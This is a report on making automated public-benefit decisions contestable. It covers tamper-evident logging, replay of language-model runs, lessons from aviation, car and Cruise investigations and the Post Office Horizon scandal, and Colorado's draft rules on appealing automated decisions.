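Beshane argues that a system, whatever its design, must either respond before the record is safely on disk or make the caller wait. RuntimeGuard-AI, which checks each request to an AI system against a fixed policy, lets the caller choose, and its receipt shows whether the record was safely stored.

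Waiting for the disk made the prototype much slower. In tests with four requests in progress at once, it took a median of 142 microseconds per request when it left the record in memory and 16 milliseconds when it waited for the disk. Throughput fell from about 27,000 requests a second to about 242. Adding more parallel workers didn't help, because the records have to go into the log one at a time to keep their order.

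The housing office should always wait for the write to succeed, because at 242 a second, a whole day's 400 applications would take less than two seconds. The decision would be harder for a firm that screens thousands of card payments a second. It might write records to disk in groups and hold back each group's payments until the write succeeds.

These results come from one machine and one simple set of rules. They also depend on the disk and operating system actually storing what they report as stored, and a single copy could be lost in a fire. Still, they are better evidence than the project had before. Beshane says the released prototype did not reproduce the performance claims in an earlier published paper on RuntimeGuard-AI, and rebuilt the system around claims that could be tested.

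NovaFabric follows the opposite rule, that its recorder must never delay the agent it records. When local storage fills up, the recorder therefore drops or summarises events. That is reasonable for a company that mainly wants to debug its agents. It would be a poor rule for benefits decisions, because a refusal that goes out an hour late does less harm than one nobody can reconstruct.

A server can confirm an upload without having indexed it. In a load test of NovaFabric with 314 machines, the server confirmed 41,774 uploads and stored all the files, but it wrote nothing to the database that was supposed to index them. The database had no tables, and the server logged no error. An operator who looked only at the confirmations would have assumed that both storage and indexing had worked.

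The office can store the decision before the letter goes out and add a second entry once the letter has gone. If the system crashes in between, a clerk can find the decision with no second entry the next morning and check whether the woman got her letter.

### Running a past decision again

A reviewer with a trustworthy record can try to replay the decision, which means running it again to see whether the result is the same. Some parts of a decision replay better than others.

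The threshold step is easy to replay because it is deterministic, meaning that the same score under the same policy always gives the same result, on any computer. A score of 43 leads to a refusal under policy 12 and an approval under the previous policy. The eligibility model should also give 43 again if the developer has kept version 4.2 and the software that ran it. Small rounding differences between computers could change the decision only for somebody right at the threshold.

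The document reader is harder to replay because it is a language model. Such models usually choose each word partly by chance. Setting a parameter called temperature to zero removes most of this randomness, but the chips that run the model may still do their arithmetic in a different order from one run to the next, and a tiny rounding difference can change which word the model chooses. A supplier that hosts the model on its own servers may also change the model without changing its name, or withdraw it.

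The usual solution is to store the language model's answers and play them back. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that files each answer under a hash of the entire request, including the prompt, the model's name and the tools it could use. During a replay, the program repeats its request and gets the stored answer. A strict mode exposes hidden inputs. If part of the program reads the clock, for instance, strict replay fails and identifies the event responsible.

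*Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out what such a replay needs. The task, code and settings must stay fixed, and the program must always do the same thing when it gets the same inputs. The log must contain every model answer, tool result and outside input that affected the run, and the order of events. The replay must check that each request matches the original before it returns the stored answer. The language model itself doesn't have to be deterministic, because the replay uses its stored answers.

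Playback can show a reviewer how the office reached a decision, but not whether the decision was right, which matters a great deal in an appeal. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes playback as consistency with the recorded context, which may not resemble the outside world. If the office replayed the March decision, the software would count the other woman's wages again and refuse again. To find out whether the refusal was right, the reviewer has to change the income from €1,490 to €850 and run model 4.2 on the corrected figure. The reviewer needs the old model for this, because the stored answers cover only what the office asked in March.

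Replay is also harder to build than these descriptions suggest. When Seyedkazemi Ardebili replayed ten recorded agent runs in NovaFabric, none called a live language model, as intended, but only two finished within five minutes. The software had stored the results of the agents' tool calls but didn't play them back, so the replayed agents tried to reach real computers over the network and got stuck. The October report describes a version that plays back many tool results and by default treats any mismatch as a failure, but nobody has repeated the experiment with it. The September paper describes two other replay modes, "exact" and "semantic", as running the agent again, but in the October version they only examine the existing record.

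A live tool call during a replay can get stuck or, worse, repeat a real action. If the housing office replayed an approval carelessly, it might pay the applicant twice. NovaFabric sorts tools by the changes they can make and blocks the riskier ones during a replay unless the operator allows them. A simpler option for the city is to run replays on a computer with no access to the payment system.

### How much do reruns vary?

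Sometimes the office will want to rerun the language model, perhaps to see whether a misread payslip was a fluke, but one rerun provides very little evidence.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compares 2,957 recorded runs of AI agents on invented financial cases. The models are now well out of date, so the pattern matters more than the exact percentages. On one task, sorting out faulty data, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases but used the same tools in the same order for only 26%. Differences in tool use are sometimes harmless, as when an agent looks up two things in a different order. But in one case, about a negative trade price, all three runs ended in "quarantine" and only one called the tool for alerting a human, which a reviewer comparing only the decisions would have missed.

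By contrast, on a different task, another model, GPT-OSS 20B, repeated its sequence of tools more often than its decision. The agreement on decisions may be partly artificial, because the program filled in a default decision when it couldn't find a valid one in an agent's answer, and the logs don't show where it did so.

The number of reruns also affects how often they all agree. Khatchadourian gives the example of a system that returns one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a reviewer who wants a 95% chance of seeing the rarer answer needs 29 runs.

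When the office sets up the system, it should fix the version of every model and prompt, and its contract should require the supplier to keep old models available until the time for appeals has passed. A name such as "document reader 2.0" may not identify a model, but a hash of the model file does, if the supplier will provide one. The log should contain the settings the software actually sent. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the logs for the Claude models recorded a temperature of zero, but the program had never sent a temperature.

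The office should also store every answer from the language model and leave as few decisions to the model as possible. For example, the document reader can copy €850 from the payslip, and ordinary code can add up the income. A caseworker can then check the uncertain step, the copying, against the payslip, and a computer can repeat the addition exactly.

When the office reruns the document reader, it should report every result. If 26 of 30 runs read the payslip as €850 and four read it as €580, the applicant's file should contain both figures and their counts. If all 30 runs give the same figure, somebody still has to check the payslip, because the model could misread it the same way every time.

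## Who may read the records, and how aviation investigates

The housing office's log can be complete, intact and replayable and still not help the woman the office refused, because it is stored on the city's own computers. Someone independent of the city has to obtain her record, understand it well enough to spot the other woman's wages, and have the power to make the city respond. A journalist might manage the first two, but could only embarrass the city into paying. Aviation has spent decades building institutions that can do all three.

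### What an airliner records

A large airliner carries two crash-protected recorders. The flight data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of measurements, such as altitude, airspeed, control positions and whether the autopilot was engaged. American rules require large airliners built since August 2002 to record 88 such measurements, and many newer aircraft record more than a thousand. The cockpit voice recorder records the crew's speech, radio calls and warning sounds. For many years the usual minimum recording length was two hours, after which new sound replaced the old.

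Two hours of cockpit sound can be too little for an investigation. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 over Oregon. The crew landed safely, but nobody switched off the voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the emergency. European rules already required new large airliners to keep 25 hours of sound, and the US Congress ordered the same later that year.

### How an accident investigation works

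The rules come from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that established the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. The country where an accident happens normally runs the investigation, through an authority that must be independent of the aviation regulator. If a Polish airline's Brazilian-built jet crashed in Spain, Spanish investigators would take charge. Poland and Brazil could each send a representative with the right to examine the wreckage, see the evidence and propose questions for witnesses.

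The investigators secure the recorders themselves and have a laboratory read them. They usually need the manufacturer's engineers to interpret the data, but those engineers act as advisers and do not run the inquiry. A preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final one within 12 months if possible. Before publishing, the investigators send a draft to the countries involved, which normally have 60 days to comment. The final report gives causes and safety recommendations. An authority that receives a recommendation has 90 days to say what action it will take, or why it will take none.

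Annex 13 makes prevention the only purpose of the investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. The reasoning is that a pilot who expects prosecution will say as little as possible. Courts can still deal with blame in separate proceedings. After an Air France Concorde crashed near Paris in 2000, French accident investigators and a French judge ran parallel inquiries. A court convicted Continental Airlines of manslaughter in 2010 because a metal strip from one of its aircraft had burst the Concorde's tyre, but an appeal court overturned the conviction in 2012.

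The same reasoning limits who can hear the recordings. Countries must use cockpit recordings and witness statements only for the investigation, unless a competent authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board may publish a transcript of the relevant parts but not the sound. Nobody may use the Board's conclusions about an accident as evidence in a damages suit, although its factual findings are admissible.

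### Learning from accidents that almost happened

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report such incidents. Pilots were wary of confessing to the body that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) now receives around 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Analysts read each report and may telephone the author. They then return the strip that identifies the author and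 put an anonymous version in a public database. They report urgent hazards directly to whoever can fix them.

To encourage reporting, the FAA does not use ASRS reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. If it learns of a violation some other way, it waives the penalty for a person who reported it within ten days, provided that the violation was inadvertent and the person had a clean record for the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation. ASRS can't measure how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people didn't report it, but a single report can reveal a hazard that no recorder was set up to detect.

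### Who was driving?

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. It was designed to study crashes in general. An EU regulation published on EUR-Lex gives its only purpose as better accident data for road safety analysis. The international rules keep it close to anonymous: UNECE's *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 02 series of amendments* (2026), which adapts those rules to automated vehicles, leaves out the vehicle's identification number, its location, anything about the user, and the date and time. (UNECE, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, hosts the forum that writes them.)

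That suits a statistician, but someone trying to settle one disputed crash needs more. *Methods to Estimate Advanced Driver Assistance System Penetration Rates* (2024) reports that US rules did not require crash recorders to store whether any automation was on, and that manufacturers used different and often complicated ways of downloading the data. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) adds that conventional recorders may miss a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist altogether, because they typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags.

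Automated cars therefore need a second kind of recorder, called a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* lists events that the recorder must store with a time stamp, including each time the automation is switched on or off, each time the car leaves the conditions it was designed for, and each fallback response. A collision also triggers a detailed recording of the car's movements and what its sensors detected. Chen and Hynd explain that in Great Britain, if the record shows that the automation was in control, the company authorised to answer for it would be legally liable, rather than the person in the driving seat. Such a recorder can keep a driver from becoming the moral crumple zone Elish described. It also serves to decide who is to blame, a purpose that Annex 13 excludes.

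On 24 June 2026, UNECE's forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which make this recorder compulsory. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said they were expected to take effect in about a month. But a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still lists Regulation No. 185 as a draft. The notice gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will fail if more than a fifth of them object. It therefore cannot take effect under that treaty before the end of January 2027.

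The regulation's recording annex covers camera images as well as events. A correction to the draft, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), made images mandatory from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it. An older industry recommendation, SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), found no evidence that recording more than five seconds before a crash would change any analysis, and suggested recording impact and rollover data for only a quarter of a second afterwards. Those periods may be long enough to explain why a car hit something, but they would be useless for explaining what it did next.

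According to UNECE's *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026), the working group on recorders met in February 2026 and could not settle whether the data must survive a fire. Aviation has required this for decades. Suppliers want less recording. In *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), CLEPA, the European parts makers' association, warns that storing non-essential data would inflate cloud costs and complicate vehicle design. That worry is reasonable for a fleet streaming video, but it hardly applies to the housing office, because its records are small.

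The scheme is weaker on access. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says that the data must be retrievable through a publicly available standard, so investigators should not need the manufacturer's own tools. Drivers can see in the car that the automation was switched on and off, but data protection rules may restrict their access to the times. Without the times, a driver accused of causing a crash could not easily use the record to show whether the automation was on when it happened.

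### Cruise shows a video

Regulators already had a case with extensive recordings to learn from. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

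Cruise's engineers had video of the whole event within hours. The next day, its staff met several regulators and tried to play them the video, but did not mention the dragging, which more than 100 employees already knew about. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that Cruise had meant the video to show what happened without staff explaining it, and that poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles maintained that the footage it saw that day ended when the car first stopped. The department learned of the dragging from another agency, asked for the full video and got it ten days after the first meeting. On 24 October, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

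Cruise's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, also left out the dragging. This was worse than the omission in the meetings, because Cruise had no technical excuse for it. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

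Cruise's files held every fact the regulators needed. A better recorder or a hash chain would have changed nothing, because the company chose what to show and what to write. In an air accident, investigators would have taken the recorder and read it themselves. The new UN regulation leaves part of this weakness in place, since it relies heavily on manufacturers to monitor their vehicles and report problems. American regulators also depend on companies' reports. In 2026, NHTSA asked to renew its crash-reporting requirement for three more years, while reducing the reporting burden and focusing more on safety-critical information. A regulator that depends on such reports should at least have the right to pull the underlying data without asking for it first, and should check a random few reports against it to see whether they are honest.

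### The Post Office and its computer

In Britain, the Post Office's records were wrong, and the people they harmed couldn't get access to the evidence. Around 2000, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by a company that later became part of Fujitsu. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran the branches, and the Post Office interpreted their contracts as making them responsible for shortfalls. When Horizon showed less cash in a branch than it should have held, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster, and often prosecuted. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people, about 700 of them in cases the Post Office brought.

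Some of the missing money had never existed. In a later case, at the Dalmellington branch in Scotland in 2015, a fault let a sub-postmistress record the same £8,000 cash delivery four times, because the screen stayed open after she pressed the button. The system then showed £24,000 more than the branch had received.

Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament dropped that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it impractical. Courts went back to a common-law presumption that a computer was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. A defendant could in theory supply such evidence, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence about Horizon.

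The Post Office accused Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £75,000. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for more information about Horizon's faults, and the court refused to halt the case when they did not get it. In 2010, a jury convicted her and a judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Three years later, a barrister advising the Post Office warned it that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified in several trials had known of faults and not disclosed them. Defendants did not learn of that advice until 2020.

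The sub-postmasters had to sue to get the system examined. In December 2019, in a case brought by 555 of them, the High Court found that Horizon had contained many faults that could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

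Tamper-evident logs might have exposed Fujitsu's changes, but they would also have preserved the four £8,000 entries unchanged. Misra needed the list of known faults, the records of who had changed branch accounts, and an expert with time to study them. A fairer rule would require an organisation that relies on a computer record in court to disclose that material before the court presumes the computer was working properly. This would create extra work for prosecutors in cases where nobody doubts the computer, such as a timestamp on a shop receipt, so a court could reasonably ask for less when the record is simple and other evidence supports it.

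### Who should see what

The housing office must provide for at least four kinds of reader. Giving them all the full records would expose other applicants' information, but a summary alone could leave out important facts, as happened in Cruise's meetings. The table shows a workable way to divide access.

| Reader | What the city should provide | What it can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Her own record in plain words: every figure and its source, the threshold, and what the caseworker did | Other applicants' files; the caseworker's name |
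| An auditor | Full records that the auditor picks at random, policy approvals, and a test copy of the software | Names and addresses, until the auditor needs to contact someone |
| The regulator | Direct access to the log, including the supplier's part | Nothing relevant to its inquiry |
| A court | The disputed record, known faults, later changes, and the means to replay the decision | Trade secrets from the public, but not from the judge |

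The applicant's access matters most for finding the mistaken wages, because she is the only person in the table who knows where she has worked. The office should tell her which employer is behind the €640. That might reveal where another woman works, but the office has already treated the entry as the applicant's, and with only the figure she would have to guess what to disprove.

EU data protection law gives her some access. She can ask for a free copy of her personal data, and the office normally has a month to answer. For solely automated decisions with serious effects, she can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025, in a case where a mobile operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible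 explanation of how the system had actually used the data, and that a complex formula was not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. A city might argue that a caseworker's 42-second confirmation means its decisions are not "solely automated", but that would be embarrassing because the city would have to say what the caseworker had contributed.

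Once the postponed duties begin, Article 21 of the EU AI Act will require the developer of a high-risk system to give authorities access to its automatic logs on a reasoned request. Like the duty to keep logs, this duty covers only logs under the developer's control. Neither law does much for an auditor the city hires. If the city can choose which files the auditor sees, or end the contract after a critical report, the auditor is only slightly more independent than Cruise's own staff were. The elected council could instead appoint the auditor for a fixed term and publish the reports itself.

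### How much of aviation would work in a benefits office?

ICAO counted 95 accidents on scheduled commercial flights worldwide in 2024, ten of them fatal. The example city alone wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year, or four every working day. Its twenty caseworkers work a total of 32,000 hours a year, so spending 32 hours investigating each wrongful refusal would use up all their time. An air accident inquiry takes far longer than 32 hours.

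The city would also have to find the wrongful refusals before it could investigate them. Investigators come to a plane crash whether or not the airline wants them, but a wrongful refusal looks like a correct one, and the person who receives it may believe it. The incentives also differ, because an airline loses an aircraft and some of its passengers' trust in a crash, while a city that pays an average benefit of €300 a month saves €3.6 million a year by wrongly refusing 1,000 people.

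So the city should save full investigations for patterns, such as the 200 people caught by the overnight threshold change, and have someone outside the benefits office decide when to open one. Another aviation practice suits everyday decisions better. Airlines that fly large aircraft must routinely analyse data from ordinary flights for problems such as unstable approaches that ended in a safe landing. The city's equivalent is to search its whole log for warning signs, such as conflicting income figures from two sources or a wage entry matched only on name and date of birth. Such a search could have found the woman's case without her having to complain.

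The separation of safety from blame needs more adjustment. An injured airline passenger can claim compensation without waiting for the investigators, because a separate treaty makes airlines pay for proven damage up to a set limit, whoever was at fault. The refused applicant has no such route. If the city copied aviation's secrecy and kept her record for safety purposes only, the office could learn from it, but she could not use it to challenge the refusal and could lose her flat. The protection should cover what caseworkers tell an inquiry about their own mistakes, and leave the decision record open to her.

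Confidential reporting would probably transfer well if a national body collected the reports from every benefits office. Caseworkers are likely to notice long before a manager does that the wage register mixes people up, but they have good reason not to say so if managers are pleased with the software. A pilot who reports to ASRS is one of many thousands, whereas a manager in an office of twenty could guess who wrote almost any report. A national body would protect caseworkers better, and it could give other cities that use the same software the kind of warning that TWA never received.

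## Building an appeal that ordinary people can use

Confidential reports from caseworkers may help later applicants, but the woman refused in March needs the office to change its decision. Her letter gives one reason, "income too high", and comes with instructions for appealing. She doesn't know how much income the office counted, where the figure came from, or that the threshold had changed the night before. She needs what researchers call contestability, the ability to challenge a decision and have it changed.

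Colorado has spelled out the steps of such an appeal in unusual detail. Its Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, signed in May 2026, covers decisions about jobs, homes, loans, insurance, education, health care and public benefits. In August, the Colorado Department of Law published draft rules to implement it, the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*. Later versions changed parts of the draft, but it is still a good model. The housing office would have to adopt it voluntarily, even in Colorado. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that, according to the department, the Act does not bind state and local governments.

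### What the letter should tell her

An appeal starts with a notice, because people rarely challenge a decision if they don't know software had a part in it. Colorado's August draft gives a company 30 days after an unfavourable decision to tell the person what it decided, what the software contributed and what any human reviewer did. The company must send the notice through two channels if it has them, such as email and post, and print any letter in at least 12-point type.

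The notice must also give the main reasons. "Internal standards or policies" is too vague under the draft, but "credit score and length of employment" is specific enough. If a score was a main reason, the company must disclose the score and the data behind it. If a single fact, such as a credit score of 580, led to automatic refusal, the company must name it.

People usually struggle to appeal because the reason they are given is true but too vague to help them. "Income too high" is about as specific as "credit score and length of employment", so a letter could arguably satisfy this part of the draft and still give the woman nothing to dispute. She could answer a letter like this one: "We counted €1,490 a month. Your payslip shows €850. The national wage register shows another €640 from the employer named below. You scored 43, and since 3 March we have refused anyone below 45." The office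 has these facts in its decision record, so it could include them in the refusal letter and spare her the 30-day wait.

Technical details can go behind a link. The draft requires the company to supply, on request, the system's name, version number and developer, and the name of every source of personal data. The company must provide these immediately to anyone who follows the link and within ten business days to anyone who writes. Few applicants can use a version number such as "model 4.2", but a welfare adviser who sees the same version in a dozen odd refusals may spot a pattern.

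Colorado published a redraft of its AI rules on 6 October. Mondaq reports that it dropped the separate duty to give the main reasons for a decision, although some of its examples still use the phrase. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) still lists the duty as a requirement, perhaps because of those examples. Dropping it would be a mistake, because a person who knows only that a system "played a role" has to guess what to appeal against.

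### Getting the figures and correcting them

Under the August draft, the woman could ask for all the personal data used in the decision, including scores and predictions, in language free of internal codes. She could then ask the company to correct any errors. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that in Colorado people can correct facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. The woman could therefore dispute the €640 income figure but not her score of 43, though the score should change once the office reruns the model with the right income. Under the draft, this rerun counts as reconsideration, and the company must send her the new result.

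Proving that a figure is wrong can be hard, especially when it concerns a job she never had. Colorado's draft handles this well by accepting her word as sufficient proof if the company got the data from somebody else and has no documents to support it. The housing office could argue that the register entry is such a document, but the entry shows only that someone with her name and date of birth earned the money. The office should have to show that she was that person.

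A correction also has to last. Under the draft, the company must correct its own systems, but the wage register is accurate, and the error came from how the office matched the two women. If a clerk only types €850 into the file, the software may fetch the other woman's wages again at the next renewal. The office needs to block that match permanently and, where it can, search by national identity number instead.

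The time limits can add up. If the woman received her notice on day 30, waited 45 days for her data and then another 45 for a review, she would get an answer on 1 July, 120 days after the refusal, even if she replied to everything the same day. The draft lets people make all their requests through one channel, at any hour and without opening a new account. The office could go further: if someone writes to say "this is wrong", it could treat the letter as a request for the data, a correction and a review together.

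### Stopping the damage while she waits

The August draft requires companies to suspend an unfavourable decision, where possible, while they correct the data or review the case. This works well when the decision takes away something a person already has. A tenant can stay in the flat, and a family can keep its energy subsidy. American constitutional law has required something similar since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their benefits.

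Suspending a refusal doesn't help a new applicant, because she wasn't receiving the benefit before it. To help her, the office would have to make interim payments. At the average benefit of €300 a month, 45 days of payments would cost about €450 per appeal. If 2,000 people appealed each year, half of them lost and the office recovered nothing from them, it would pay about €450,000 a year to people who weren't entitled to it. That is an eighth of the €3.6 million a year that the city keeps by wrongly refusing people. A cheaper version would pay only applicants who dispute a specific fact or face eviction.

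Businesses dislike the pause. SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, argues in its *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Draft Rules September 3 2026* (2026) that the Act gives the department no authority to require it. National Law Review reports that the October redraft kept a pause for data correction, again where possible. American credit card law offers a precedent, since it bars a card issuer from trying to collect a disputed amount while the customer properly disputes a billing error.

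### Who should review the decision

The Act sets a fairly demanding standard for human review. In the Senate's version of 6 May, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a trained reviewer who can change the decision, considers the available primary evidence and does not default to the software's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it. The caseworker who confirmed the March refusal in 42 seconds did not open the register entry, and would fail the standard for that reason alone.

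The August draft also requires independence: whenever feasible, the reviewer must be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. Senior managers must not steer the result, and the company must protect the reviewer from retaliation. SIFMA counters that competence and authority matter, not separation within the organisation. If an office can have only one, competence surely matters more than independence, since a reviewer who can't read a payslip can't judge an appeal that depends on one. But a skilled reviewer may still hesitate to overrule the manager who decides on promotions. An office of twenty may find it easiest to exchange appeals with an office in another city. Mondaq reports that the October redraft allows outside reviewers if the contract protects their individual decisions from the company's influence.

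The August draft also bars automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review. The reason is probably automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough independent checking. A reviewer who uses a second model to check the first may defer to both. The October redraft lets reviewers use tools that only summarise, organise or translate information. Translation seems harmless if someone checks the important passages. Summaries are riskier, because one that gives the woman's income as €1,490 and omits the weak match could largely determine the outcome of her appeal.

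Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the rules go beyond the statute, which Crenshaw says requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. But the Senate's text also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the system's output. Crenshaw has a better case against the more detailed requirements, such as those on who may supervise whom.

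Colorado's right to review applies only as far as review is "commercially reasonable". Under the August draft, that depends on the harm, whether it can be undone, the cost, the company's size and the supply of qualified reviewers. Review is presumed reasonable when someone suffers a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, unless the company proves otherwise with specific evidence.

### A refused lease renewal

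The August draft applies these rules to a property company that uses software to decide whose leases to renew. The software analyzes two years of rent payments and rule violations among a group of low-income tenants and predicts that one of them won't pay, so the company declines to renew that tenant's lease. The tenant asks for the data and finds that the list of violations doesn't mention that some investigations cleared the tenant. The tenant requests a review and encloses the evidence.

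The reviewer first has to decide what kind of review could change the result. Checking or rerunning the software could not, because it would still have no information about the investigations, so the reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence and decide whether it changes the outcome. The next question is whether this review is commercially reasonable, which the draft presumes because the tenant stands to lose a home. The company could avoid the review only by proving that it was technically or financially impossible, or that it could not change the outcome.

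In a second version, the data is correct. The tenant has no violations and has always paid in full and on time, yet the software still predicts trouble. The reviewer, who knows how the software is supposed to work, suspects a fault and has it audited. If the audit finds one, the company can repair the software and run the decision again. If it can't repair it, the reviewer has to decide the case afresh from the evidence. (Rerunning the software sits awkwardly with the ban on automated help, but it makes sense if the reviewer treats the new output as something to check.)

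In a third, less reassuring example, a shop refuses a customer a credit card because their credit score is below its threshold. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and upholds the refusal without looking at any other evidence. By the same reasoning, a reviewer could uphold most of the 200 refusals that followed the housing office's overnight change, because the software applied the new threshold correctly. A reviewer of individual cases may have no power to question whether 45 was a sensible threshold. The office should at least require the reviewer to report such questions to someone who can change the policy.

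### The answer, the remedy and the next appeal

Colorado's August draft gives the company ten days to acknowledge a request for review and 45 days to complete it. The answer must state whether the reviewer upheld the decision, what kind of review took place, which factors mattered and why. The reasons must address the person's own evidence, so a general description of how the software works isn't enough, and neither is the standard letter that many people get when they complain.

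The company must also record the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review, the evidence available, what the reviewer could learn about the software, the result and a written justification. An auditor can use this record to tell a careful review from another 42-second click. The Act requires companies to keep their compliance records for at least three years, compared with the six-month minimum for logs under the EU AI Act.

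The draft is weaker where it treats a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful, because a reviewer who reverses every refusal may be as careless as one who reverses none. The Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that people at the public hearing on 26 October disagreed about whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether it changed the result.

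A successful appeal should remedy the effects of the refusal as well as reverse it. If the woman wins on 1 July, she needs about four months of back payments, or €1,200 at the average rate, and perhaps a letter to her landlord. The draft concentrates on the decision itself and offers little to a tenant whose flat has already gone to someone else. That makes the pause more valuable for housing than for, say, a credit card.

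If the reviewer gets it wrong, the person needs somewhere else to appeal, and Colorado's law offers little. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that the Act gives individuals no new right to sue. The attorney general enforces it and, through 2030, must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before seeking penalties. A complaint to the attorney general may improve the company's behaviour, but the person still needs a tribunal that can order the company to renew the lease.

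Even that enforcement is on hold. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's earlier AI law in federal court, and the US Department of Justice joined the case in April 2026. The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) describes an agreed order of 27 April. It bars the attorney general from investigating or penalising violations of the old law or its replacement that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The state adopted its final rules on 19 November, and xAI has 28 days from then, until 17 December, to make that request. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) points out that xAI may decide not to. The order does not suspend the Act itself, so companies' duties still begin on 1 January 2027.

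Anyone designing an appeal process from the draft rules should check them against the adopted text. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) confirms that the final rules keep the 30-day disclosure, the right to correct data, the right to human review where commercially reasonable, and the company's burden of proof. It doesn't mention the 45-day limit, the pause, or the reviewer's independence. SIFMA had opposed the last two.

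### How other laws handle appeals

Other laws cover different parts of this sequence. The table compares what starts each right with what a person can then demand.

| Law | What starts the right | What the person can demand | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's Act | Software materially influences an important decision | Notice, data, correction, human review | Review only where commercially reasonable; no new right to sue |
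| California's privacy rules | Software replaces, or nearly replaces, human judgement | Notice, an explanation, and an opt-out or a human appeal | Public benefits and insurance |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with serious effects | Human intervention, a chance to comment, a challenge | Disputes over what "solely" means |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a listed high-risk system, with serious effects | A clear explanation | No right to have the decision changed |
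| UK's 2025 Act | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to comment, human intervention, a challenge | Decisions with a modest amount of human involvement |
| EU Digital Services Act | An online platform removes content or restricts an account | Reasons, an internal complaint, outside dispute settlement | The outside ruling is not binding |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, bans solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person has the right to human intervention, to give their view and to contest the decision. A benefits office would normally rely on a law instead, and that law must provide its own suitable safeguards.

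An obvious way around the word "solely" is to have someone click "confirm". The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, Article 22 would not have covered SCHUFA, and the lender could not have explained a score it hadn't calculated. The housing office's caseworkers also draw strongly on a score, so the same reasoning might apply to them, although the SCHUFA case involved two separate organisations.

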